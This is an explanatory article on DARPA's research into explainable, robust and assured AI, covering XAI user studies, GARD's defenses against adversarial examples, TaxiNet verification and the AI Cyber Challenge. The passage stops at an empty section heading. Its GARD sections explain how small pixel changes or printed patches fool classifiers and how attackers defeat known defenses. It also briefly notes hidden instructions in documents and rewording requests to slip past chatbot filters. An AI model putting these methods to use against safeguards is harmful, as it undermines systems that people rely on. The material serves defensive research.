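# DARPA's research on trustworthy, explainable and assured AI

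## What DARPA is and how its AI programs work

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the United States military. President Dwight Eisenhower founded it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, so that a rival's technology would not surprise the country again. The agency is part of the Department of Defense, which US government documents of 2026 call the Department of War. DARPA helped fund the development of the internet, stealth aircraft and miniature GPS receivers, and it has funded research on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1960s.

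Since 2017 several of its programs have dealt with whether people can rely on AI. They pay universities and companies to build systems that users can understand, that withstand attack and that come with evidence of safe behavior. The main efforts are these:

| Name | Aim | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | Machine learning that gives users reasons for its outputs | 2017–2021 |
| Assured Autonomy | Evidence that autonomous machines with learning components stay within safe limits | Call for proposals in 2017 |
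| AI Next | Umbrella campaign for new and existing AI programs | Began 2018, now complete |
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) | Defenses against inputs that someone has designed to make AI fail | Call for proposals in 2019 |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Competition to build software that finds and repairs security flaws without human help | 2023–2025 |
| AI Forward | Workshops and small projects on trustworthy AI | Began 2023 |
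| AI Forge | University research on understanding, controlling and protecting advanced AI | Began 2026 |

### From an idea to a handover

DARPA runs no laboratories of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) put the agency's staff at just over 200 government employees, about 100 of them program managers. Companies did 62% of DARPA's research by value in fiscal year 2020, universities 18% and the government's own researchers 11%. DARPA calls the organizations that do the work "performers".

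A program manager designs each program, chooses the teams and runs it. According to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, the appointment lasts two years and may be extended to four. In *Innovation at DARPA*, an account of its working culture, DARPA (2016) gave the usual term as four or five years. At that time, managers wore their end date on their identity badges.

Applicants for the job bring a program idea and present it by answering a set of questions written by George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the mid-1970s. They explain, without jargon, what they are trying to do, how it is done today and what the limits of current practice are. They also cover novelty, benefit, risk and cost, and describe the midterm and final "exams" that would show success. A serving manager revises a proposal for months and defends it before the technical office and an agency-wide council, after which the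 director and deputy director decide. The exams are hard to define for research on trust, because the manager has to turn a word like "understandable" into something a team can pass or fail.

Program managers at the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that funds university research, have less freedom than those at DARPA. They generally inherit existing programs and choose projects mainly by outside reviewers' rankings. The Congressional Research Service noted that DARPA managers may consult reviewers but are not required to.

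The XAI program followed the usual sequence. In August 2016 the Information Innovation Office (I2O), one of DARPA's six technical offices, published a call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), with David Gunning as program manager. Teams had until November 1 to apply and would start in May 2017. DARPA wanted several teams to build rival systems, each combining a machine learning model with an interface that presented the reasons for the model's outputs. One more team would study the psychology of explanation. The government would supply the evaluator and took no bids for that role.

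The plan divided four years into two phases. For the first 18 months, the teams would demonstrate their systems on test problems of their own choosing. For the next 30 months, they would work on common problems from the evaluator in two areas: classifying events in collections of mixed media, and choosing actions for a simulated autonomous system. Common problems help prevent teams from picking the problems their methods handle best, but the protection was partial because DARPA also planned for the evaluator to develop the problems with the teams.

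Throughout a program, the manager compares progress with the original plan's milestones and can stop work that falls short. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service worry that the constant turnover of managers can lead DARPA to repeat old work because nobody remembers it. They also object that current and former managers recruit their successors, often from the same networks. DARPA defended the turnover in 2016 by arguing that long memories also do harm, because an idea that failed once may succeed after other technologies have caught up.

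The last stage is transition, DARPA's term for handing results over to a military, government or commercial user. A military service may take over a technology and fund its further development, or a company may turn it into a product that the military later buys. In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), an interview at a Washington research institute, Matt Turek, then I2O's deputy director, said the commercial route is sometimes the most efficient. Many prototypes never reach a user, and people in the field call this gap the "valley of death". The program manager Matt Hepburn estimated in *Innovation at DARPA* that transition may take five or ten years. Programs typically last three to five years and managers now leave after four at most, so the manager who promised a benefit has often left before anyone can tell whether the program delivered it.

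### Trustworthy, explainable, robust and assured

"Trustworthy" is the broadest of DARPA's terms. I2O's stated goal, according to DARPA (2023), was AI that we can "trust with our lives and not be foolish to do so". DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* describes technology that operates reliably, interacts appropriately with people and serves national needs ethically. Neither wording gives an engineer much to measure, and the individual programs have worked on narrower properties:

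- Explainable AI gives its users reasons for its outputs. A related word is interpretability, which in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) covers any method of making an AI system's behavior and effects understandable to people.
- Robust AI keeps working correctly when conditions are difficult. Adversarial robustness is its ability to do so when someone deliberately tries to make it fail.
- Assured AI comes with evidence, from before and during use, that it will behave within stated limits.

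A military example shows how much these differ. Suppose an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, scans drone photographs and alerts an analyst to a tank beside a road. The analyst must decide whether to pass the alert to a commander.

An explanation might highlight the parts of the picture that led to the label. The alert looks sound if these are the gun barrel and the tracks, but the analyst has reason to doubt it if they are the tire marks in the mud nearby. An explanation doesn't protect against an opponent who has tampered with the scene. Turek described a printed sticker, or "adversarial patch", that can make a classifier mistake a tank for a school bus. No alert appears in that case, so the analyst has no explanation to check. Detecting the tank would require a classifier that is robust to such tampering.

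Robustness against stickers does not help if the developers trained the classifier on summer photographs and it is now snowing. In this case the analyst needs assurance, in the form of test records with the error rate for given terrain, weather and altitude, and a monitor that warns when a new picture falls outside the tested conditions. This evidence can justify acting on an alert that the system does not explain. However, it describes the classifier's record over many pictures and does not show whether a particular alert is an error.

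A system with all three properties could still serve the analyst badly. People can trust an accurate system too little, or accept every alert because the display looks convincing. DARPA warned in the AI Forge document that automatic explanations may be fluent but misrepresent what the model did, and so encourage too much trust.

DARPA officials have often failed to distinguish between these properties. For example, Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) lists questions that a user should be able to ask an AI system, including both "Why did you do that?" and "When do you fail?" An explanation of one decision may answer the first question, but answering the second requires test results.

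### The three waves and AI Next

DARPA justified its spending in this field with a history of AI in three "waves". Arati Prabhakar, then the agency's director, set out this history in the slides *Powerful But Limited*, and DARPA (2018) later gave the waves dates and one-word labels.

Handcrafted knowledge ("describe") was the wave of the 1960s to the 1980s. Experts wrote down rules and the computer applied them. Peter Highnam, then DARPA's deputy director, gave a Senate subcommittee the example of tax preparation software and added that the cost of writing rules by hand limits where the method can work (Highnam, 2019, *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*). Statistical learning ("recognize") followed in the 1990s. Its programs learn patterns from large numbers of examples, and they brought advances in language understanding, navigation and perception. Contextual adaptation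 ("explain") was the wave DARPA hoped to start. Its machines would detect that a situation was new, adjust to it and give reasons for what they did.

DARPA (2018) announced AI Next on September 7, 2018, and listed four faults of statistical learning. The systems needed large amounts of good data, did not adapt to changing conditions, offered few guarantees of performance and could not explain their results to users. The scheme of waves is partly a sales argument, since it places the agency's next investment at the end of a historical sequence. In a March 2023 interview, DefenseScoop's *How DARPA’s AI Forward program seeks ‘new directions’*, Turek said that no successful example of the promised wave had yet appeared, and put ChatGPT in the wave of statistical learning. But he was also struck by how broadly capable such models had become, and they had done so without the mixture of rules and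 statistics that DARPA expected to need. The complaints about explanations and guarantees have held up better, and both appear again in the research agenda of AI Forge.

AI Next was "a multi-year investment of more than $2 billion in new and existing programs". Only part of it concerned trust. DARPA's five areas were:

- automating office work, for example vetting a security clearance in a week or approving a software system for use in a day;
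- making AI more robust and reliable;
- protecting machine learning from attack;
- reducing its appetite for power and data;
- developing new algorithms, including ones for explanation and common sense.

DARPA's *AI Next*, a later summary, counted some 50 programs in the campaign.

The $2 billion may have included little new money. Cornillie's *Can Pentagon Bridge Artificial Intelligence's 'Valley of Death'?*, a Bloomberg Government analysis published soon after the announcement, found that DARPA already expected to spend $448 million on AI in fiscal 2019, up from $307 million in 2017. Five years at the 2019 rate would come to $2.24 billion, so DARPA could reach the advertised sum without increasing its annual spending. The director, Steven Walker, described a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" that would include all of the agency's AI investments, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's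 *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*. Highnam told the Senate that AI Next was "simply a continuing part" of a historic investment. The figure is best read as DARPA's total AI spending over the period, and it doesn't show how much the agency spent on trustworthy AI.

The campaign used AI Exploration, a faster way of funding research that DARPA had introduced in July 2018. Projects start within three months of their announcement, and researchers then have 18 months to establish whether an idea is feasible.

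### AI Forward

AI Forward focused on trustworthy AI. DARPA conceived it before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), Kathleen Fisher, then I2O's director, said the reason was that AI was delivering extraordinary new capabilities but fell short on trustworthiness, and that researchers struggled to understand why it worked in some cases.

DARPA named three directions for research. Foundational theory would establish what AI systems can do and what their limits are. AI engineering would let people build systems that work predictably outside the laboratory. Human-AI teaming would make machines into partners for people of varied backgrounds. Turek compared the engineering problem to building bridges. A bridge engineer knows the load and the span, divides the structure into beams, and can calculate how the parts will behave together. AI developers,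 in Turek's comparison, put up a bridge, drive trucks over it, and build it differently if it falls down.

About 200 people from companies, universities and government attended two DARPA workshops in summer 2023, one online and one in Boston. A panel of government experts chose them from written applications. The outside facilitator limited each workshop to 100 people, and DARPA did not admit observers. Participants grouped about 800 suggestions, tested them in small teams and narrowed them to 35. Each workshop ended with three-page papers and ten-minute videos. One of the most popular themes was human-AI alignment, which participants took to include systems that recognize what a person intends and ways of stating that intent formally. Others were how to describe social norms and values, and how to defend against people who would use values as a weapon.

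DARPA gave the papers to its program managers as raw material, and three AI Exploration projects followed:

- DARPA's *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* (FACT) looked for ways to slow a conversation with a chatbot when the stakes are high. The software might state its own assumptions and ask whether they are valid, or ask whether the user has explored other options.
- DARPA's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (EMHAT) set out to simulate people working with AI. Researchers would compare how often such teams complete a task with a baseline, and observe how the AI adapts to its simulated partners.
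- DARPA's *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery* (FoundSci) aimed at an "autonomous scientist" that proposes hypotheses and experiments and keeps track of its own uncertainty.

These efforts were small. DARPA offered up to $1 million for FoundSci, according to Defense One's *DARPA seeks AI-powered ‘autonomous scientist’ to help researchers* (2023). FACT and EMHAT concern human-AI teaming, and FoundSci applies AI to science. None of the three was mainly an attempt to develop the theory that Turek's bridge builders lacked.

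DARPA (2026) announced on May 20 that it had renamed I2O the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), reviving the name of the DARPA office that supported early research on computing and networks in the 1960s. Its director, Patrick Lincoln, said the name reflected a focus on the first principles of computing power and resilience. DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* linked the change to a shift under the second Trump administration, in which DARPA has added faster deployment of AI to its long-term research.

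The office still wants "trustworthy, understandable AI" for soldiers. It also says in DARPA's *About the Information Processing Techniques Office* that it will reduce the risk of "misalignment of machine actions and human interests", a concern close to the alignment theme of the 2023 workshops. Misalignment can occur without an attacker or an unfamiliar picture, because a machine can carry out a task competently and still do something that the people it is meant to serve do not want.

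## Laboratory tests of explanations and of defenses against attack

The XAI program and GARD both depended heavily on controlled experiments. XAI researchers gave volunteers explanations of an AI system's behavior and measured whether the volunteers then understood or used it better. GARD researchers attacked AI systems and measured how well the defenses worked.

### Test problems and measures in the XAI program

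DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. One is an intelligence analyst who gets recommendations from software that searches large collections of video, images and text. The software raises many false alarms, and the analyst must choose which findings to report. The other is an operator who directs autonomous vehicles, reviews what they did on a mission and decides which tasks to give them next. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, call the analyst's problem "data analytics" and the operator's "autonomy". Of the eleven teams that built explainable systems, five worked on analytics, three on autonomy and three on both. They mostly used public collections of images and text, simulators and video games.

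The twelfth team, on the psychology of explanation, came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, Michigan Technological University and the company MacroCognition. Clancey, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, describes the team's job as formulating psychological models of explanation and presenting them to AI researchers. In the team's account, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, set out, a good explanation improves the user's "mental model", meaning the user's understanding of how the AI works. A better mental model then leads to better performance and better-placed trust. Each link in this chain needs its own measure:

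- **Quality of the explanation:** independent judges check it for properties such as clarity and precision, and users rate how satisfying it is.
- **Understanding:** users describe how the system works, or predict what it will do next.
- **Task performance:** researchers score how well users do the job with the AI's help.
- **Trust:** researchers check whether users rely on the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

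Satisfaction is the easiest of these measures to collect, but it reflects only how people feel. Early evidence for the rating scale was also weak. Eight volunteers gave good explanations an average of 42.75 points and deliberately bad ones 30.00, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

DARPA dropped its plan to test the teams on common problems because the organizers came to think a wider range of problems would teach them more. Gunning, Eric Vorm, Yunyan Wang and Matt Turek, who ran, evaluated or advised the program, described the change in a 2021 retrospective in *Applied AI Letters*. Vorm's group at the Naval Research Laboratory instead scored the design of each team's user studies. The scoring could reveal badly designed experiments, but not which of the eleven approaches worked best on the same task.

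### How RISE explains an image classifier

Many teams produced saliency maps, which color the parts of a picture that mattered most to a classifier's decision. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, developed one method at Boston University with XAI funding. It needs no access to the inside of the classifier and works by covering parts of the picture at random:

1. Divide the picture into a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells and switch each cell on or off with equal probability.
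2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture, blur its edges and shift it by a random amount. The result is a mask that leaves some regions visible and darkens others.
3. Put the masked picture through the classifier and record its score for the category in question, for example "cow".
4. Repeat with thousands of masks. The researchers used 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another.
5. Average the masks, giving more weight to those that produced high scores.

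As a formula, this is

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

Here S(λ) is the importance of pixel λ, I is the picture, Mᵢ is one of the N masks, and Mᵢ(λ) is its value at that pixel, from 0 (dark) to 1 (visible). The sign ⊙ means multiplying the picture and mask pixel by pixel, and f is the classifier's score. The sum Σ runs over all the masks. Dividing the sum by N times E[M], the average value of a mask, gives an average score for the copies in which the pixel was visible.

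One test picture showed a flock of sheep in which the classifier had also found a cow. If, to use invented numbers, the "cow" score averages 0.6 when a black sheep in the flock is visible and 0.1 when it is hidden, its pixels get an importance of 0.6. A patch of grass gets 0.35, because the sheep is visible in only half of the copies that show the grass. The real map highlighted the black sheep, which suggested that the classifier had seen too few black sheep in training.

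To test the maps, the researchers deleted pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the classifier's score fell. A faster fall gives a smaller area under the curve, which indicates a better map. On a widely used network, the area was 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME, an older method that also does not use the network's internal values, and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, which does. However, RISE was slow, and some of its maps were noisy.

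This test deliberately leaves people out, because a map can be correct even if it looks wrong to a person. For example, a classifier may recognize cars by the road beneath them, in which case a correct map highlights the road. But a correct map can still be of little use. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a picture of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the picture the network used, but not how it used them.

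*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also partly funded by the XAI program, measured how closely a network's individual units correspond to concepts that people recognize. The match was significantly closer than expected by chance. The program's Raytheon BBN team wanted to turn such matches into sentences saying, for example, that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars.

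### What happened when people used the explanations

Explanations can help people predict when an AI will fail. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) tested a program that answers questions about photographs. Ninety participants looked at a photograph and a question and predicted whether the program would answer correctly. Fifteen saw no explanations, while five other groups of 15 saw heat maps, labeled objects, sentences or a combination. Over 10,513 trials, people with explanations predicted better, but the gain was statistically significant only when the program's answer was wrong.

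In the same experiment, participants who rated an explanation as more helpful made worse predictions when the program was wrong. Convincing explanations for wrong answers are the most dangerous kind for an analyst, yet they would count as successes in a satisfaction survey.

More explanation also has drawbacks. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people without AI training watch an AI play a simple strategy game. One group saw only the game. The other three also saw saliency maps, bars showing the points the AI expected from each action, or both. People who saw both described the AI's strategy significantly better than those who saw only the game. But at three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the worst at predicting the AI's next move and the group with none was the best, apparently because people tried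 to use everything they had seen. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

The choice of comparison also matters. *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020) reports an experiment in which 220 online workers picked out true news stories to share. The researchers kept 201 of them for analysis. Of the stories shared by people with an AI assistant and full explanations, 75.05% were true, compared with 68.4% for people with no AI. But the explanations brought no significant improvement over the same assistant without them. Without this second comparison, the benefit would have appeared to come from the explanations, when it may have come from the AI's predictions.

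Participants whose assistant highlighted keywords agreed with it on only 51% of stories, compared with about 70% in the other groups. The researchers interpreted this as a healthy loss of trust in a system that judged stories by their vocabulary, but that is doubtful because they had set the assistant to be right 75% of the time in every group.

The program's most encouraging result came from Charles River Analytics. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), Druce, Niehaus and colleagues had players of the video game StarCraft II defend a base with two groups of soldiers, one of which they could hand over to an AI. The researchers rigged the AI to fail in about a third of the rounds, for example when an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the number of soldiers was odd. After studying explanations of the AI's past actions, players scored better and made better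 choices about when to use it. Some lured enemies out of the bottom left. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations.

The conditions were favorable, though, because players had a simple rule to discover, and an experimenter took them through the display and had them read explanations aloud. Even so, some players understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way.

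About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, about 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example online. The retrospective concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone, just as a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to a colleague. It did not combine the studies into an overall estimate of how much explanations help.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarized in *Confirmation bias* (2025), found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Losses were typical in decision tasks. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 studies in that analysis to see whether participants had learned how their decisions turned out. Explanations were associated with better results than either the person or the AI achieved alone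 when participants got this feedback, and with worse results when they did not. This is a correlation across studies that differed in other ways, but a causal link is plausible because people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe. Much of the evidence also comes from older systems, and *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which uses AI agents to keep such a review up to date, warns that the findings may not apply to newer ones.

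### Does an explainable model have to be less accurate?

DARPA started from the assumption that more accurate models are harder to explain. A chart in its call for proposals showed deep learning as accurate but opaque, and decision trees, which reach a result through a series of simple questions, as less accurate but easier to understand. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. Gunning and Aha themselves called it "notional".

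Rudin's counterexamples come mostly from data in tables. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models helped more, because it exposed data errors that the team could correct. Rudin also reported that three simple rules based on age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial product used in US courts that draws on more than 130 factors.

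This led Rudin to reject much of what the XAI program was trying to do. A separate explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would make the complex model unnecessary, while one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot tell which ones. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin therefore wanted models that people can read directly. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) adds that common tools can highlight variables with no statistical relationship to the outcome.

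The program's own results also weakened its assumption. According to the retrospective, training a system to give explanations can improve its accuracy because the explanations serve as extra training material, though the organizers added that this may not hold in all cases. The finding only partly supports Rudin, because people still cannot read the network itself, even when it has learned to produce explanations.

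The disagreement is hardest to settle for photographs and video, which made up much of the analysts' problem. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult vision benchmarks. But "interpretable" has a looser meaning for vision models than for a list of three rules, and Rudin accepts that it is much harder to define for images. A general trade-off looks unlikely on this evidence, but developers would have to build both a readable model and an opaque one to find out whether the readable one can do as well on drone video.

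### Adversarial examples and GARD

The Charles River team found a different problem while trying to explain an AI that played the Atari game Amidar. The AI dodged enemies and scored about as well as a person, but the explanations made no sense. The researchers then removed enemies or marked part of the board as already visited, and the AI's score fell sharply. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations, so there was no general strategy to explain.

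An attacker would choose changes that do as much damage as possible. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail, usually in a way that would not mislead a person. Tiny changes to an image can be enough because their effects add up over many pixels. A hypothetical classifier might multiply each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.02 or −0.02, add the results and answer "tank" if the total is above zero. If a photograph scores 1.5, an attacker can change every pixel by 0.01, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction lowers the score. The total falls by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2, to −0.5, and the classifier no longer answers "tank", though the picture looks the same to a person.

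When DARPA planned GARD, researchers had already published dozens of attacks and defenses. According to DARPA's *GARD*, most defenses of the time worked only against particular attacks, and the usual tests were too simple to show much about security. The program sought a theory of why models are vulnerable, defenses against broad classes of attack, and tests based on realistic scenarios.

A standard defense is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while they are training it. Its objective is

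min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The picture is x and its correct label is y. The attacker adds a change δ, whose size ‖δ‖ is at most ε. The model f has adjustable internal numbers θ, and the loss L measures how wrong its answer is. E is the average over the training pictures. The "max" is the attacker's search for the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the "min" is the developer's search for the θ that keeps the average of this worst-case loss as low as possible.

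In practice a computer alternates between the two. It finds which way to change each pixel to increase the loss, takes several small steps in that direction without exceeding ε, and then adjusts θ so that the model does better on the altered picture. This slows training, and the protection applies to the kind of change used in training. A printed sticker alters a few pixels completely, so a model trained against faint changes everywhere may still misclassify a picture containing one. The search can also miss the worst change, so some researchers try to prove mathematically that no change within the limit can make the model misclassify the picture.

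### An attacker who knows the defense

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team protects a classifier with a filter that smooths each picture before it is classified. The team takes 1,000 photographs that the classifier labels correctly and attacks them as if there were no filter. The filter removes most of the alterations, so only 50 attacks succeed, and the team reports 95% accuracy under attack. A second attacker, who knows about the filter, searches for changes that survive smoothing. Now 700 attacks succeed, and accuracy is 30%.

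The lower figure matters for security because an enemy may learn about the filter by capturing the equipment, buying a similar product, or trying inputs and watching the results. The 30% is an upper limit, since a more skillful attacker might reduce it further. Researchers who test their own defense also have an incentive to use a weak attack, because it makes the defense look strong.

GARD gave researchers shared tools. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lets them attack and defend models. Armory is a virtual testbed where they can repeat an evaluation under the same conditions. APRICOT is a dataset for studying how well physical adversarial patches work against object detectors, which find and label things in a picture. A team could add a defense from the toolbox to a detector, then use Armory to compare the detector's performance on APRICOT's images with and without the defense. Google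 Research contributed sample defenses, called "test dummies", that illustrate common approaches.

A fixed dataset cannot test a defense against an attacker who knows how it works. The patches in APRICOT were made before any new defense that is tested on them, so nobody designed them to defeat it. Testing on the same patches allows a fair comparison between defenses, but a team still has to build new attacks against its own defense.

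Language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not fit the min-max formula well. The formula assumes a small change to an otherwise honest input, but a chatbot's user can type anything, and an attacker can hide instructions in a document the model will read. No obvious ε separates permitted text from forbidden text. The point about informed attackers still applies, because blocking a list of known malicious requests does not show that a filter can stop someone who keeps rewording a request until it gets through.

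### From the laboratory to the field

The volunteers in the XAI studies included students, gamers and online workers, who differ from intelligence analysts in what they know and in the consequences they would face for a mistake. The researchers also set how often the AI failed, at one prediction in four in the news study and about one round in three in StarCraft. The failure rate matters because Alipour and colleagues' explanations helped mainly when the AI was wrong. If a fielded system fails once in a thousand cases, its users will seldom see an error that an explanation could reveal, and they may have stopped reading explanations by the time one occurs. An analyst who reports a tank may also never find out whether it was there, and so would lack the feedback that was associated with good results in the 2025 re-analysis.

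The conditions of an attack depend partly on the enemy. A printed patch can be weaker than a digital attack because it has to work at the right distance and angle, in poor light and through an unfamiliar camera. But an enemy can choose methods that no test scenario included, such as throwing a tarpaulin over a tank. DARPA's later program SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to come closer to these conditions by building a "red team", a group that attacks AI-enabled military equipment to find its weaknesses.

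## Trials of autonomous machines and of automatic software repair

The effect of an image classifier's mistake depends on how the rest of the machine responds. An aircraft's steering system might correct for one bad estimate, but a series of them could take the aircraft off the runway. DARPA tested complete systems in Assured Autonomy, which covered vehicles and aircraft, and in the AI Cyber Challenge, which covered software repair.

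### Assured Autonomy

Engineers have traditionally established a machine's safety once, through a rigorous design process and system tests. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, this approach assumes that the machine will not keep learning in service. Even a machine that does not keep learning may meet conditions missing from its training examples, such as the snow in the tank example.

The program's answer was "continual assurance", in which engineers verify what they can at design time but treat the result as provisional. During operation, a monitor checks for conditions that the evidence does not cover. Engineers also keep an assurance case, which DARPA defines as a chain of reasoning that establishes a claim from given evidence, and revise it as new evidence arrives. For example, an airport might let an aircraft taxi by itself only in dry weather until trials in rain support a broader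 claim.

University teams worked on verifying TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system. A camera on the right wing films the runway. A neural network uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline and the direction it is pointing, and a conventional controller steers it back toward the line. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the line.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran TaxiNet about 4,000 times in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, the weather and the starting position. The aircraft began up to 8 meters off the line and had to come within 1.5 meters of it in ten seconds, then stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It succeeded in 55% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

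Failures clustered in the early morning, on clear afternoons and near an intersection with another runway. The team suspected that the aircraft's shadow caused the afternoon failures, and the erratic results disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator. They also repeated failed runs with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimate. Every run then succeeded, so the network's estimates had caused the failures, not the controller.

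The team trained a new network on the same number of pictures, but took them in more varied conditions and included more from the start of the runway and the intersection. The success rate rose to 86% and runway departures fell to 0.5%, but the aircraft still typically strayed several meters from the line near the intersection. Fremont and colleagues considered a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though Boeing never meant to deploy this prototype.

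In a separate trial on a small test aircraft, the monitor detected an obstacle and triggered a detour, and it stopped the aircraft when something obscured the camera, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020). The announcement doesn't give the number of trials or false alarms. Other teams tried their tools on an Army vehicle and an undersea vehicle.

A mathematical proof can rule out failures that simulation might miss, but only for a simplified model of the machine. For example, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), another study of TaxiNet, assumes that the controller and the aircraft move in discrete steps. According to *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), the camera and the network are the hardest parts to model because real pictures vary so much.

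A later DARPA program, CLARA, opened for proposals in February 2026. DARPA's *CLARA* describes closely combining machine learning with automated reasoning, which derives conclusions from explicit logical rules, so that a proof can accompany each output. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, program manager Grosof (2026) asked for full verifiability with an error rate no worse than that of the best existing systems. One of Grosof's examples is a rule against striking a target too close to a school bus. A proof could show that the software applied the rule correctly, but the software could still allow a strike near a bus it failed to recognize.

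### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

A repaired program is easier to check than a taxiing aircraft, because a computer can repeat the exact input that made the program crash. DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a civilian agency. The entrants' automatic repair tools are called cyber reasoning systems. Their targets were open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse, written in the languages C and Java. A system works in four steps:

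1. **Find a possible flaw.** The standard method, fuzzing, runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. A language model can also read the code and suggest where a mistake may be.
2. **Prove it.** The system produces an input that triggers the flaw, which the organizers called a "proof of vulnerability".
3. **Write a patch,** a change to the source code that removes the flaw.
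4. **Test the patch.** The system rebuilds the program, runs the triggering input again and runs the project's own tests to check that everything else still works. If a test fails, it tries another patch.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a detailed analysis of the final, that the scoring rewarded whatever would save a software maintainer the most work. A patch was worth up to 6 points, and an input that triggered a flaw was worth up to 2. Teams also received bug reports from other tools and earned up to 1 point for judging whether a report was correct. Linking the input, patch and report for the same flaw in a "bundle" earned up to 7 points, but any wrong link turned the reward into a penalty. Submissions other than bundles lost up to half their value as the deadline approached.

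The organizers then multiplied each challenge's score by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. A team lost almost nothing at 90% accuracy, about 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%. This was lenient, since few maintainers would tolerate a tool that was wrong half the time. It still decided second place. Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, lost 16.3 points to the penalty and finished 8.7 points behind the New York security company Trail of Bits.

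A semifinal in August 2024 reduced 42 teams to seven, and each finalist received $2 million to improve its system, according to Trail of Bits (2025). In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours, each with a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million and Theori won $1.5 million.

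### Two ways of using language models

Team Atlanta put reliability first. Its system, Atlantis, was a group of independent systems that shared as little as possible, so that one could fail without stopping the others. The team extended traditional analysis tools and gave language models several roles. In some parts of Atlantis, a model only supplied a fuzzer with promising inputs. In others, it offered guesses that the software treated as hints, so a wrong guess wasted time but did no other harm. In a few, a model explored the code by itself and wrote triggering inputs. The team submitted a patch only when it had a triggering input to test the patch with.

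Theori (2025) called its approach "LLM-first". Large language models (LLMs) worked on every step, with fuzzing and conventional analysis as a backup. This design produces many suspected flaws, most of them false alarms. One conventional tool that Theori kept as a source of leads was wrong about 99.9% of the time. The system therefore filtered the reports in two stages. First, a single model call rated how likely each report was to be real, at a cost of about $0.001. A model with tools for browsing the code then investigated the top fifth, at about $0.50 each. For 10,000 reports, this costs about $1,010, compared with $5,000 for investigating them all.

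Theori's system started work on a patch and on an input to trigger the flaw at the same time, and it could submit the patch without proof that the flaw was real. Team Atlanta credited it with three correct patches submitted without proof. But only 31.7% of Theori's patches were accurate, compared with 83.8% of Team Atlanta's. Zhang and colleagues found that the bad submissions came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because parallel jobs produced duplicates. The gap is therefore weak evidence against patching without proof.

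Theori spent $11,500 on language models for its "LLM-first" system, less than Team Atlanta's $29,400, though Theori's system also stopped working partway through the final.

### What the systems found and repaired

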